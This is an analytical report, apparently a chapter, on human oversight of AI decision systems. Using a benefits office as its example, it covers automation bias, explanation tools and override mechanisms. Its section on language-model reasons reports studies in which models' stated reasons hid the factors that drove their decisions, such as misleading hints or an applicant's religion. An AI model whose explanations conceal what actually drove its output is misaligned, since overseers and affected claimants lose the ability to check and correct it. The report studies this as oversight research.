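This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which is rarely right. If a missed error does k times as much harm as a wrong override, the condition becomes kHp > F(1 − p). For the benefits office, this is 12k > 49, so review still does more good than harm if a missed error is more than about four times as harmful as a wrong override. That is plausible if wrong overrides only delay payments, but much less plausible if they result in refusals. The office has to decide how much harm each kind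 of error does before it can say whether its review works, and it should also count the caseworkers' time.

It can also reduce the harm from false alarms. If an override sends the claim to a senior colleague instead of taking effect at once, she has 61 claims to recheck, which is manageable, and she may restore many of the 49 correct recommendations.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

People who expect few errors tend to demand stronger evidence before they report one. This is partly rational. Suppose a caseworker with a sensitivity of 1.9 wanted the fewest possible wrong decisions. She should reject a recommendation only if the evidence she sees is at least 49 times as likely to appear with a wrong recommendation as with a right one. If suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong recommendations, as the theory usually assumes, she would catch about 3 of the 20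 errors and make about one wrong override a day. The office would end up with between 18 and 19 wrong decisions, only slightly fewer than the 20 it would have without review.

No change in her attitude would improve on that total. Telling her to be more vigilant would raise her catch rate but raise her false alarms by more. To reduce errors substantially, the office has to raise her sensitivity, for example by giving her documents that reveal the mistake or more time to read them.

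Experiments confirm that people shift their criterion for reporting a target according to how common targets are. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelled images in blocks where the target was rare or common. They missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms when targets were common. In one version, when 10% of the images contained the target, individuals missed more than half of the targets.

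Combining several people's judgments usually reduced errors in this experiment, but it did not reduce misses in that condition, because when each person overlooks most targets, the majority will too. This weakens the case for adding a second reviewer to catch rare errors. If both caseworkers expect the software to be right, the second is likely to miss the errors that the first missed.

The shift can also go the other way. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that radiologists unknowingly change their threshold when an AI system puts high-risk examinations in a separate list, because cancer is more common there than in ordinary screening.

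Wrong recommendations are rare, which probably also keeps people from learning to recognize them. Each of the office's five caseworkers sees 200 recommendations a day, of which about four are wrong. Unless someone later tells them which ones were wrong, they have little chance to learn what the software's mistakes look like.

### Doctors working with a failing system

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether medical professionals notice when an AI system malfunctions. Thirty physicians and 18 final-year medical students each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of AI recommendations. The researchers edited the recommendations to control how many were wrong and told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation.

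The recommendations were right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with an image from a different recording, as another sign that something had broken.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants could be right only by rejecting it, and 58% is also their catch rate. They were more accurate than the failing system but less accurate than people who classified the sounds without its advice.

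In the first block, participants scored 81%, but they would have scored 90% by accepting every recommendation. They must have rejected at least one in eleven of the correct recommendations, and more if they also rejected the wrong one.

Few participants realised that the system was getting worse. After the experiment, 6 of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned it unprompted. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed a drop in reliability. People can evidently reject many individual outputs without concluding that the whole system is failing, so an owner can't rely on front-line staff to report drift.

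Trust in the system fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale as its recommendations went from nearly always right to always wrong. Participants' confidence in their own classifications fell by about the same amount. The group that first classified each sound unaided became less sure of those unaided answers, although the answers did not become significantly less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted their own judgment when they should have doubted the AI.

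All participants in the experiment saw the blocks in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results. The last block combined wrong recommendations with mismatched images, so their effects can't be separated. Nearly half the participants had no professional experience, although experience made no difference to the results. The collapse was abrupt and complete, so it should have been easier to notice than most real malfunctions, which may be more gradual or affect only certain patients.

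### Wrong advice from language models

A language model can give reasons for its diagnosis, whereas a heart-sound classifier gives a one-word answer, and wrong reasoning may be as fluent as right reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course that included the critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

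Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with the altered advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. These scores cover all six cases, including three in which both groups received the same advice. If the errors lowered scores only in the other three cases, the difference in those cases was about 28 percentage points.

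*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, although doing so was voluntary. Making an AI tool optional for staff therefore offers little protection against its mistakes.

The trial can't show whether the training worked because it had no untrained group, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The training may have prevented even larger losses. But the trial does show that 20 hours of instruction did not make these physicians immune to wrong AI outputs.

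The same research group later tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

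The traffic light adds information about which outputs are wrong, so it can raise sensitivity in the signal detection sense, whereas a general accuracy figure mainly affects how suspicious people are of every output. The trial combined the two, so it is unclear which worked. The method may also work less well outside the experiment. The researchers inserted the errors into one model's advice, and three other models were likely to disagree with those errors. But models make some of the same mistakes, and in those cases the light would be green for a wrong answer.

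### Experience helps, but not reliably

Much of the concern about automation bias in medicine comes from a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. As Sánchez describes it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

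Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

Expertise seemed to help more in a 2025 study of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, with and without AI. On scans where the AI gave a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when they saw the false findings. Very experienced readers gave that rating to 19 of 30 both times. Each group had few readers, so this is weak evidence that experts are safe from being misled, but it suggests that expertise protects people better on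 some tasks than on others.

These experiments concern misleading suggestions, but an AI system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers detected a median of 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The study was small and deliberately included many errors, but its result matters for any tool that highlights problems. If the benefits software flags suspicious income figures, caseworkers may look less carefully at those it doesn't flag.

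Some apparent automation bias may be ordinary error. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 study with trainee doctors, counts a response as biased if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, but a trainee might have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, discusses a stricter measure that counts only cases in which someone first judges correctly and then switches to the system's wrong answer. This measure isolates the influence of the advice, but it requires people to answer before seeing the advice, which may change how they respond.

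In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers gave physicians identical wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases, so the bias does not seem to depend on any special faith in machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude towards AI. Requiring a written report for every override adds this kind of work.

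### Whether people and AI do better together

Synergy, in which people and AI do better together than either would alone, has proved hard to achieve. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations.

People with AI did better than people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses appeared in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as most overseers do. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, there was an average gain, but it was not statistically significant.

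How well the combination did depended most on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same set-up for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. This is probably because people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

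This gives Bainbridge's old objection some empirical support, since staff find it hardest to improve on a system that is more accurate than they are. Excessive trust isn't always the problem. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians diagnosed difficult written cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians with access evidently failed to use much of what the model got right.

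The average in the meta-analysis may still understate what people could achieve. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind it. In the typical study, participants did about 30 tasks in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included such feedback.

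People and AI together tended to perform better in studies with feedback than in studies without it, most clearly where the AI also explained its outputs. This evidence is correlational because no study varied feedback experimentally, and the difference across all studies was uncertain. But feedback plausibly helps, and a benefits office can provide it cheaply. When a claimant wins an appeal, the office should tell the caseworker who accepted the AI's wrong refusal. It should also tell caseworkers when they have overturned a correct recommendation to refuse, but most offices will have to look for these mistakes, because a claimant has no reason to appeal against a payment.

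Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest dividing the work differently. In nearly all the experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person's decision was final. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts in advance. The average result of those three was positive, but far too uncertain to support a conclusion. In the benefits office, the software might calculate entitlements while caseworkers establish the income figures.

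### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is the best-known procedure meant to reduce automation bias. It makes people pause before accepting an AI's answer, for example by having them record their own answer before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it with 199 people recruited online. For each pictured meal, participants had to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a similar-tasting substitute with fewer.

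Some participants worked without AI. Others immediately saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation, and one version also warned them when the system was uncertain. The remaining three groups each had a different form of forcing. Participants had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it.

Cognitive forcing significantly reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing them the suggestion and explanation immediately, but some participants still followed wrong advice when they would have chosen better alone. Participants liked the most effective designs least. These designs helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than people who don't, so a procedure that improves an office's average performance may do little for the staff who most need help.

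Schlicker and colleagues used the version in which people answer first and found no improvement. In the last block, participants who had classified the sound before seeing the AI's recommendation were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% of those who saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group and large individual differences, this is not good evidence that forcing does harm, but it does count against treating the procedure as a dependable safeguard. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing procedures also failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric assessments of violence risk. A small sample is not an obvious explanation for that result.

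The studies differ in several ways that could explain the results. The online participants had little at stake and may not have thought much about the meals until the procedure made them. Participants in the heart-sound experiment had to listen to each recording in both conditions, so there was less inattention for forcing to correct.

The information available after a disagreement may matter more. In the meal experiment, participants could compare their choice with the AI's list of recognised ingredients and its estimates of carbohydrates and flavour. Forcing also gave physicians an independent opinion, but one who heard a normal heartbeat and then read "abnormal" got no reason for the AI's answer. She could replay the sound, but otherwise she had to weigh her own uncertain judgment against a system with a reported accuracy of 96%.

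If this is right, forcing should work best where people can settle a disagreement by checking a fact. A caseworker could enter the income from the pay slip before the software shows its figure, then look at the slip again if the two differ. She would gain less from recording a general impression of whether the claimant is entitled to help. No experiment described here has tested this distinction directly, and entering the income first would take up part of the two minutes she has for each claim.

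### What laboratory tasks leave out

Experimenters need wrong outputs to study, so they include many more than most working systems produce. Suggestions were wrong 30% of the time in the main mammography test, half the time in the language-model trial and every time in the last heart-sound block. Sánchez rightly warns against reading the mammography figures as estimates for routine screening. But the high error rates do not necessarily exaggerate automation bias, because people become more suspicious when errors are common. The catch rate for a rare error in daily work could be even lower than in the laboratory. Fewer people in total will be harmed in daily work, because there are fewer errors to miss.

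Mistakes in laboratory tasks also have no real consequences. A radiologist who misses a cancer in a test set harms nobody, and an online worker paid a fixed sum per task has a reason to hurry. In the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. All four used experts on tasks that matched their real work. Other studies with experts and realistic tasks did find the bias, but their evidence for it was much weaker. This is a serious objection to generalising from online participants. It is a weaker objection to the heart-sound and language-model experiments, which gave medically trained people medical tasks and still found large effects.

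Real doctors can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, which can help them catch wrong outputs. But they also work with interruptions and fatigue, and they may have seen the same system be right for months, all of which can make errors easier to miss. Time pressure has had inconsistent effects across the studies that *Stuck on Suggestions* reviews.

Evidence from actual practice is more encouraging, but it concerns the overall results of screening with AI rather than how well people catch its errors. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening or screening with AI support. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. The share of healthy women correctly cleared was the same in both groups, and cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no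 more common with AI. A system can therefore improve care overall even if its users are bad at catching its mistakes, provided it is right often enough.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, another real-world trial, looked for signs that specialists were copying a chatbot's assessments. It found no systematic difference in diagnosis, tests or treatment between the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's reports and the notes of those who had not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying in that clinic, but it does not show how often doctors caught the chatbot's errors, because the researchers did not examine what the doctors did when it was wrong.

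Trials of this kind seldom measure that. Sánchez observes that researchers usually design trials large enough to detect benefits, but rarely large enough to detect harms. If the benefits office made fewer wrong decisions in total after introducing the software, that would be good for claimants, but the office would still not know whether its caseworkers had caught 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations or none.

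## Explanations: what they show the overseer and whether they help

If caseworkers miss wrong recommendations because nothing on the screen marks them, an obvious remedy is for the software to show the reasons for every recommendation. An explanation is any information about why a system gave an output, whether it comes from the system itself or from a separate method. Article 14 of the AI Act mentions interpretation tools as an aid to reading outputs correctly. Gaube and colleagues suggest that effective oversight may require explanations and displays of uncertainty.

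Suppose the software recommends refusing a claim and displays the reason "income too high". The explanation is unfaithful if the software based its recommendation on the claimant's postcode instead. The caseworker has misunderstood it if she thinks someone has verified the income. Even a faithful explanation that she understands may not help. If the software misread the pay slip, "income too high" correctly describes why it recommended refusal, and she may accept the wrong refusal more readily. An owner needs separate evidence on faithfulness, understanding and usefulness, because a tool can do well on one and badly on the others.

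### What the main kinds of explanation compute

*Feature attribution* gives each input, or feature, a share of the model's output. One of the most widely used methods, SHAP, is based on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint project among the partners. The method needs the model, the claim and a set of typical claims. It estimates what the model's output would be if the model knew only some of the features, usually by filling in the rest from typical claims. The share of feature i is its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could become known:

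φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's output when it is given only the features in S.

Suppose the software estimates the probability that a claim is invalid from income and savings alone. The estimate is 20% if it knows neither, 50% if it knows the income, 30% if it knows the savings and 80% if it knows both. With two features there are two possible orders, and each counts for half:

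Income: ½ (50 − 20) + ½ (80 − 30) = 40 points

Savings: ½ (30 − 20) + ½ (80 − 50) = 20 points

The shares add up to the 60-point difference between a typical claim and this one. The caseworker sees two bars, and the income bar is twice as long as the other.

The bars describe the model's arithmetic, though they can look like findings about the claimant. If the software misread €1,400 on a pay slip as €2,400, the income bar would probably be longer, and the wrong refusal would look better supported. The bars also hide how features work together. Income alone adds 30 points and savings alone adds 10. Together they add a further 20 points on top of that, which the method divides equally between them. When the method fills in missing features from other claims, it can also create unrealistic combinations, such as a 19-year-old with a retirement pension. The shares then depend partly on the model's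 output for those combinations.

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change to the input that would change the output. A bank's explanation might read "approved if income were 200 higher", whereas for a benefits claim the income would have to be lower. The tool takes the claim, the model, a list of features it may change and a measure of how large a change is, and searches for the smallest change that turns a refusal into an approval. This can help the caseworker check the decision by showing that a €200 misreading of the pay slip would change it but a €20 misreading would not.

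However, most claims have several counterfactuals. The model might also approve this claim if the household had another child or €3,000 less in savings, and the designer's measure of distance determines which counterfactual appears on the screen. A caseworker who reads only about income is not prompted to check the household.

Language models can also write counterfactuals for their own decisions, without any search. With one prompt in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to identify the words that looked like evidence before changing them. These explanations were more concise and closer to what a person would have written, but less faithful to the models' behaviour.

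An *example-based explanation* searches an archive and shows the most similar past claims with their outcomes. If the software has misread the income, it searches with the wrong figure and finds people who really did earn too much, so their correct refusals appear to confirm a wrong one. Unless the model itself works by comparing cases, the examples show only what the claim resembles, not how the model reached its decision. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites a stock-trading experiment in which the AI displayed high confidence and people followed its wrong advice more often when it came with examples than with features or rules.

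### What a confidence score is worth

A confidence score is supposed to show how likely an output is to be right. It is calibrated if, for instance, 90% of the outputs with a score of 90% are right.

Suppose the benefits software displays 99% on 800 of the day's 1,000 recommendations and 94% on the other 200. If the scores are calibrated, 8 of the 800 are wrong and 12 of the 200. Caseworkers then know to focus on the smaller group, where errors are six times as common as in the larger one. Reviewing that group reduces the number of wrong decisions if the catch rate is more than about 16 times the false alarm rate, compared with 49 times across all claims.

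Now suppose that 16 of the 800 are wrong and 4 of the 200. Both groups are right 98% of the time, so the scores say nothing about which claims to check. But a common summary of calibration, the average gap between stated and actual accuracy, would still look excellent:

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 percentage points

Software that displayed 98% on every claim would have no gap and would be just as useless for finding errors. An owner should therefore ask for the actual error rate at each score, measured on cases like its own.

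Language models often express confidence in words. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), people relied on answers worded with certainty about 65% of the time. The study combined this figure with how often each model was confidently wrong to estimate the risk that someone relies on a wrong but confident answer. The risk was nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Both models are now old, but the 65% figure depends on readers as well as on models.

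### Reasons and sources from language models

A language model can write a plausible reason for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, and the reason may not describe what produced the answer. Researchers test whether it does by editing the input and, if the answer changes, checking whether the model's stated reasoning mentions the edit.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, added misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or leaked information, to 498 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 12 open-weight models. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged its influence in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Young also cites earlier tests by Chen and colleagues, in which the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

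Users often see only the final answer, which reveals even less. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 responses that had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the model's working but not in its visible answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. The visible answer contained such words only about a third of the time. Word matching is crude because it misses paraphrases and counts words like "source" that may be there for another reason. Short answers also have less room to mention the hint, but a caseworker who reads only the short answer still misses that information.

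In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, which is closer to office work, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models decide on job, loan and university applications. They created two versions of each application that differed in one attribute, and looked for attributes that shifted decisions but rarely appeared among the stated reasons. One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the other, saying that good creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed, it mentioned religion in its reasoning only 12.4% of the time.

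No reviewer could find this by reading one application and its explanation, because each explanation is reasonable on its own. An owner can find it with the same kind of test. Suppose the benefits office takes 500 old claims and makes two versions of each that differ only in the claimant's first name. The software approves 30 claims only under one name and 10 only under the other. That is a difference of 20 in 500, or 4 percentage points, and chance would produce such an uneven split less than 1% of the time. The test requires the two versions to differ in only one respect, which is difficult to achieve. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of their candidate attributes because the rewritten applications failed a quality check.

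Newer models have the same problem. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, among others. The models' stated reasons left out factors that changed their decisions and emphasised factors that had little effect.

Cited sources are more useful to an overseer because she can check them without knowing how the model works. If the software cites a paragraph of the benefit rules, she can read it and see whether it supports the refusal. The paragraph may be real and on the right subject but not support the refusal, so a citation helps little if nobody reads it. *VArify* (2026) points out that explanations and citations can require extensive reading. It also cites a study in which experts on knowledge graphs (diagrams of linked facts) trusted wrong outputs too much when helpful-looking visualisations accompanied them.

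### Liking and understanding an explanation

People often value explanations that do not improve their decisions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants welcomed the explanations and spent more time looking at that part of the screen, but they accepted about as many recommendations as before and were no more confident in their decisions. The study concludes that the explanation served as reassurance rather than as evidence to evaluate.

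Understanding the model better does not necessarily change decisions either. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Martens and colleagues, who used a language model to turn a model's SHAP values into short stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the raw values in 93% of cases and understood the model's reasoning much better, but the stories did not change how often they agreed with its decisions.

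These results suggest that organisations should be careful about how they choose explanation tools. If an office runs a pilot and asks caseworkers whether the explanations are clear and helpful, it will probably get good ratings, but it will still not know whether its staff catch more errors.

### What explanations do to reliance

In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was right. Much of the later research has tested whether that result holds generally.

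*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of experiments in which people chose between two options. Among 7,706 participants, those who saw explanations with the AI's advice did 0.09 standard deviations better than those who saw the advice alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). The difference was 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies with a low risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Feature attribution had an average effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could easily be due to chance, so there is no good evidence for preferring one kind of explanation in general.

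These averages measure overall accuracy, which can improve even if people catch no more errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right for exactly 75% of the cars. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people accepted from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they overrode went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants made more correct decisions because they agreed more often with a system that was usually right. No group averaged more than 67% of decisions correct, while accepting every recommendation would have scored 75%.

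In the benefits office, where caseworkers overturn 49 correct recommendations a day, an explanation that reduced false alarms would spare many claimants a wrong decision. But it would be misleading to present this benefit as a way of catching the software's mistakes.

Showing more of a system's working can make its errors harder to catch. Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the car's photos and on its technical data. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the advice was no more reliable when the two assessments agreed, but people treated agreement as confirmation, and the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 41.9% to 35.8%. Disagreement between the assessments did not change their decisions.

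Marusich and colleagues tested explanations written in fluent prose. Their 320 participants predicted whether students had passed a course or whether people earned more than a certain amount. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction, and others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect predictions without making people more accurate, even though participants learned after every case whether they had been right.

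Results from medicine are more favourable. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% with AI predictions and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The same people worked under both conditions, so practice may account for part of the gain. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a similar experiment with 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. They scored 82.5% unaided and 87.7% with AI. Adding heatmaps of the regions that influenced the AI raised this to 88.5%, but the extra gain was not statistically significant.

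Explanations can also expose a mistake directly, since a bad reason can be easier to recognise than a wrong answer. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people without medical training interpreted radiology reports. When both they and the AI had been wrong, they moved to the right answer after seeing the AI's explanation for its wrong one.

### Do explanations help only by making checks cheaper?

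In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested that the results are mixed because people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit, and that explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking easier. Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that explanations rarely help people outperform the AI because they rarely let anyone verify its answer.

The benefits office example shows how much the time per check matters. With 20 wrong recommendations in 1,000, a caseworker has to check 50 claims on average to find one error. If each check takes 90 seconds, finding an error takes 75 minutes, and her employer may see no benefit from the first 49 checks. If the software displays the relevant line of the pay slip beside the figure it extracted, a check might take 10 seconds, and finding an error about 8 minutes. A paragraph explaining why the income is too high adds reading time, and the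 caseworker still has to open the pay slip to check it.

Some of the evidence fits this account well. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two earlier studies. Explanations helped people recognise deceptive texts, which is hard to do unaided. They did little to help people judge whether a text was positive or negative, because they contained hardly anything that readers couldn't already see.

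In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 students to judge whether a language model's answers to maths problems were right. The students were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. The sample is too small to show that justifications do harm, but they weren't much help to people who could do the maths themselves.

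Zhu and colleagues then used other language models as judges to find out what makes wrong answers easier to spot. Errors were no easier to spot in justifications from more accurate models, and rewording the text did not help. Comparing an answer with the model's other attempts at the same problem helped, as did adding the results of an outside fact-check. Both methods give the reader information that the original justification lacked. A provider could do the same for the benefits office by checking the extracted income against the tax records and displaying any difference.

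Explanations and confidence scores can help overseers even when they don't make individual claims easier to check. A well-calibrated confidence score, for example, helps caseworkers choose which claims to check. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts who first received an explanation of how an AI generally worked became better at judging their own ability, and so at deciding when to delegate a task to the AI.

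Making checks easy may not be enough either. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulated a group of people who influence one another's habits. Making checking easier did not improve the outcome on its own, because people still copied colleagues who didn't check. Letting people see others checking worked much better. A simulation can't establish how real offices behave, but it is plausible that a caseworker will skip even a 10-second check if nobody around her does it.

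### What to ask of an explanation tool

An owner should first ask the provider how the tool produces its explanations and how anyone has tested their faithfulness. One test for feature attribution is to replace an important feature with a typical value and see whether the output changes. In the two-feature example, replacing the income should lower the estimate from 80% to 30%. If the estimate hardly changes, the long income bar is wrong. The owner can test a language model's stated reasons with paired claims like those described above. If the provider can't show that the reasons are faithful, caseworkers should treat them as arguments to check, not as a record of how the software produced its output.

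The owner should also ask to see explanations for outputs that were wrong. Demonstrations tend to use correct outputs, for which almost any explanation looks sensible. The benefits office could take twenty past errors, including misread pay slips, and check whether each explanation gives the caseworker something to compare with an independent document. An explanation that only restates the software's figures is unlikely to reveal that they are wrong.

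The office then has to test the tool on its own staff. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, suggest controlled experiments to find which explanations best support oversight, though they warn that such studies take considerable expertise and money. A simple version would give comparable caseworkers the same past claims, with and without explanations, and count the errors they catch separately from their false alarms. It should also record the time per claim, since an explanation that takes 40 seconds to read uses a third of the two minutes available.

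A further test shows whether anyone is using the explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which researchers randomly recombined the features and their contributions in an explanation, so that the reasons no longer made sense. They then gave these explanations to clinicians without telling them about the change. The benefits office could run the same test on closed claims. If caseworkers accept as many recommendations with scrambled reasons as with real ones, having an explanation reassures them regardless of what it says.

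An office whose tool fails these tests may still have grounds to keep it. Claimants need reasons they can dispute, and a faithful explanation can help them do so even if it doesn't help the caseworker. But the office should not count the tool among its safeguards against wrong recommendations, or give caseworkers less time per claim because the software now provides explanations.

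## Overriding, reversing and stopping a system

A caseworker who spots a wrong recommendation to refuse a claim still has to prevent or reverse the refusal. If the recommendation is only on her screen, she can ignore it. If the refusal has already taken effect, someone has to undo it. If the software misreads every pay slip from a large employer, correcting one claim at a time will be too slow, and someone has to switch the software off.

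### Four kinds of intervention

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, an overseer must be able to *disregard* an output, *override* it before it takes effect, *reverse* effects it has already had, or *stop* the whole system and leave it in a safe state. Each intervention depends on the software, the office's procedure and the person:

| Intervention | What the software must supply | What the procedure must supply | What the person must supply | A typical failure |
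|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard | A way to complete the case without the output | Permission and time to work unaided | The skill to decide alone | The form will not close without a recommendation |
| Override | A decision field she can edit and later steps respect | Clear rules on who may change what | A view of the right result | No access: she can add a comment but not change the decision |
| Reverse | A record of everything the output set off, and a way to undo it | Someone responsible for tracing and repairing the effects | Knowledge of what the error did to the affected person | No undo: the office corrects its file, but the payment system keeps the old decision |
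| Stop | A switch that halts every route by which outputs take effect | A named person who may use it, and a fallback process | Willingness to act on incomplete evidence | No fallback: nobody can handle the waiting cases, so the system keeps running |

An override can fail without anyone noticing. For example, if the software recalculates all open claims overnight, it may replace the caseworker's approval with its original refusal. AESIA recommends that the system record both what it proposed or did and what the responsible person finally did. Comparing that record with the payments would expose the problem.

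Some effects can't be reversed. If a claimant loses three months of benefit and then loses her flat because she can't pay the rent, the office can repay the benefit but can't give her back the flat. The EDPS gives the example of police arresting people whom a system picked out, then releasing them after a human assessment. For this reason, AESIA advises against letting high-risk systems act before people review the results.

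In both of its worked examples, an insulin pump and a system that grants aid, a person validates each proposal before it takes effect. This is sensible for aid, because the decisions don't have to be immediate. It would not work for a pump that adjusts the dose every few minutes, because no doctor could approve each change in time.

Stopping the whole system is the most drastic intervention and the hardest to prepare for. AESIA wants every high-risk system to have a means of immediate deactivation and a business continuity plan for restoring the work it supported. The benefits office would need such a plan because its caseworkers couldn't keep up without the software. If each claim took ten minutes to assess, five caseworkers working seven hours each could assess only 210 of the day's 1,000 claims. After a five-day week, nearly 4,000 people would be waiting.

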